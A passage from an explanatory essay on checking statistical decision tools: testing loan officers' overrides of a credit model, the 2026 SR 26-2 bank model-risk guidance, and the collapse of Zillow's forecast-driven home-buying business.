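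Analysts should separate overrides by direction, because a lender can see whether the applicants its staff approved repaid, but not whether those they declined would have. Suppose a bank earns 100 from a repaid loan, loses 900 on a default and normally lends only below a 10% risk. Its staff approve 200 applicants whom the tool scored at 12%, and 14 of them (7%) default. The bank earns 18,600 from the others and loses 12,600 on the defaults, so these overrides make a profit of 6,000. The staff knew something useful about these applicants, and the reasons they logged may show what the model should include.

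Refusals are harder to check because the bank has to lend to a random sample of the applicants its staff refused. Suppose staff also turned away 300 applicants to whom the tool gave a 6% chance of default. If the bank lends to 60 of them and 9 default, the default rate is 15%. That is above the bank's 10% cutoff, but 60 loans are too few to show that the staff were right, because the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 24%. At the same default rate, the bank would need about 240 loans for the whole plausible range to lie above the cutoff, and it would lose about 12,000 on them. Whether that is worth paying depends on how many such refusals it makes each year.

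The bank can also use the log to compare each person with the tool at the same approval rate, as in the bail study. When each person has handled few cases, it is usually more practical to analyse types of override. The bank could check whether overrides based on a change of employer do better than those based on an applicant's manner, then test the result on later cases. If it used the same cases for the test, some useless reasons would look good by luck.

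The organisation should not use the raw log to punish people. Reprimands would discourage good overrides and teach staff to choose whichever reason nobody questions, which would make the log much less informative.

### Giving somebody the power to challenge the model

Evidence that a tool is failing is of little use if nobody can act on it. American bank regulators have considered this problem longer than most. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on managing model risk, with the shorter SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps effective challenge, the critical review of models described earlier.

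Suppose an analyst finds that applicants scored at a 10% risk of default have been defaulting at a rate of 15%. She needs expertise to rule out bad luck. She needs independence because a manager whose bonus depends on the number of loans might prefer not to hear the finding. She also needs enough authority to make the lending department change the model or the cutoff.

SR 26-2 describes several ways for banks to check a model. Validation, which normally comes before the model is first used, examines whether its design, data and assumptions make sense. Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened. Monitoring continues after launch, in case customers, products or the market change. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validating it, the guidance suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. The amount of checking should depend on how important the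 model is, and banks should also consider whether several models could fail together because they share data or assumptions.

Banks often buy models from vendors that keep the code or data secret. The regulators say the same principles still apply. A bank that can't inspect a vendor's formula can still compare the model's scores with its own customers' repayment records, and should do so even if the vendor reports excellent results elsewhere.

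The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is not binding. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) confirms that departing from it will not by itself bring criticism from supervisors, though they can still act if poor management of models leads to illegal or unsafe practices. Generative AI and AI agents are excluded because they are new and changing quickly, so banks have to rely on their general risk controls for some of their most powerful software. Simple arithmetic and fixed rules are also excluded, so a formula like the one behind Robodebt would probably not count as a model.

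The guidance also focuses on whether the model works and gives little attention to what staff do with the output. A bank could follow all of it and still not know whether its loan officers' overrides make money. The guidance does recommend using outcomes to test expert judgement when a model's design depends heavily on it. Banks could sensibly test overrides the same way.

### Zillow's home-buying business

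The failed house-trading business of Zillow, an American property website, shows the problems such controls would have to handle. Zillow bought, renovated and resold homes, using its own price forecasts to decide what to offer. On 2 November 2021 it announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It had just reduced the recorded value of its homes by about $304 million, because it had paid more for many of them than it now expected to resell them for.

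Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, told shareholders that house prices had been far harder to forecast than the company had expected, and that continuing would have made its finances too volatile. The company had also struggled to renovate homes fast enough and had stopped making new offers in October. These are the company's own explanations. The losses are documented, but it is much less clear how much the forecasting model contributed to them.

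Shareholders who sued Zillow alleged that managers had raised offers above the model's figures to buy more homes. If so, part of the loss came from people overriding the model, and a more accurate forecast would not have prevented that part. Barton's explanation to shareholders, however, emphasised forecasting.

Zillow's offers may also have attracted houses worth less than its model estimated. Suppose the model values two homes at $300,000 each, but one is worth $310,000 and the other, which has damp, is worth $290,000. If the owners know this and Zillow offers each of them $300,000, only the owner of the damp house accepts. The model's valuations are right on average, yet the company loses $10,000 on every house it buys. Any firm that makes offers to better-informed sellers faces this risk, but how much it contributed to Zillow's losses is conjecture.

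Ordinary outcomes analysis would have compared the forecasts with resale prices, but Zillow didn't learn those prices until months after each purchase. Between July and September 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, so it was buying homes about three times as fast as it was learning what earlier purchases would sell for. Limiting purchases until more homes had sold would have reduced the losses whichever explanation is right, but someone would have needed the authority to impose that limit while the business was trying to grow.
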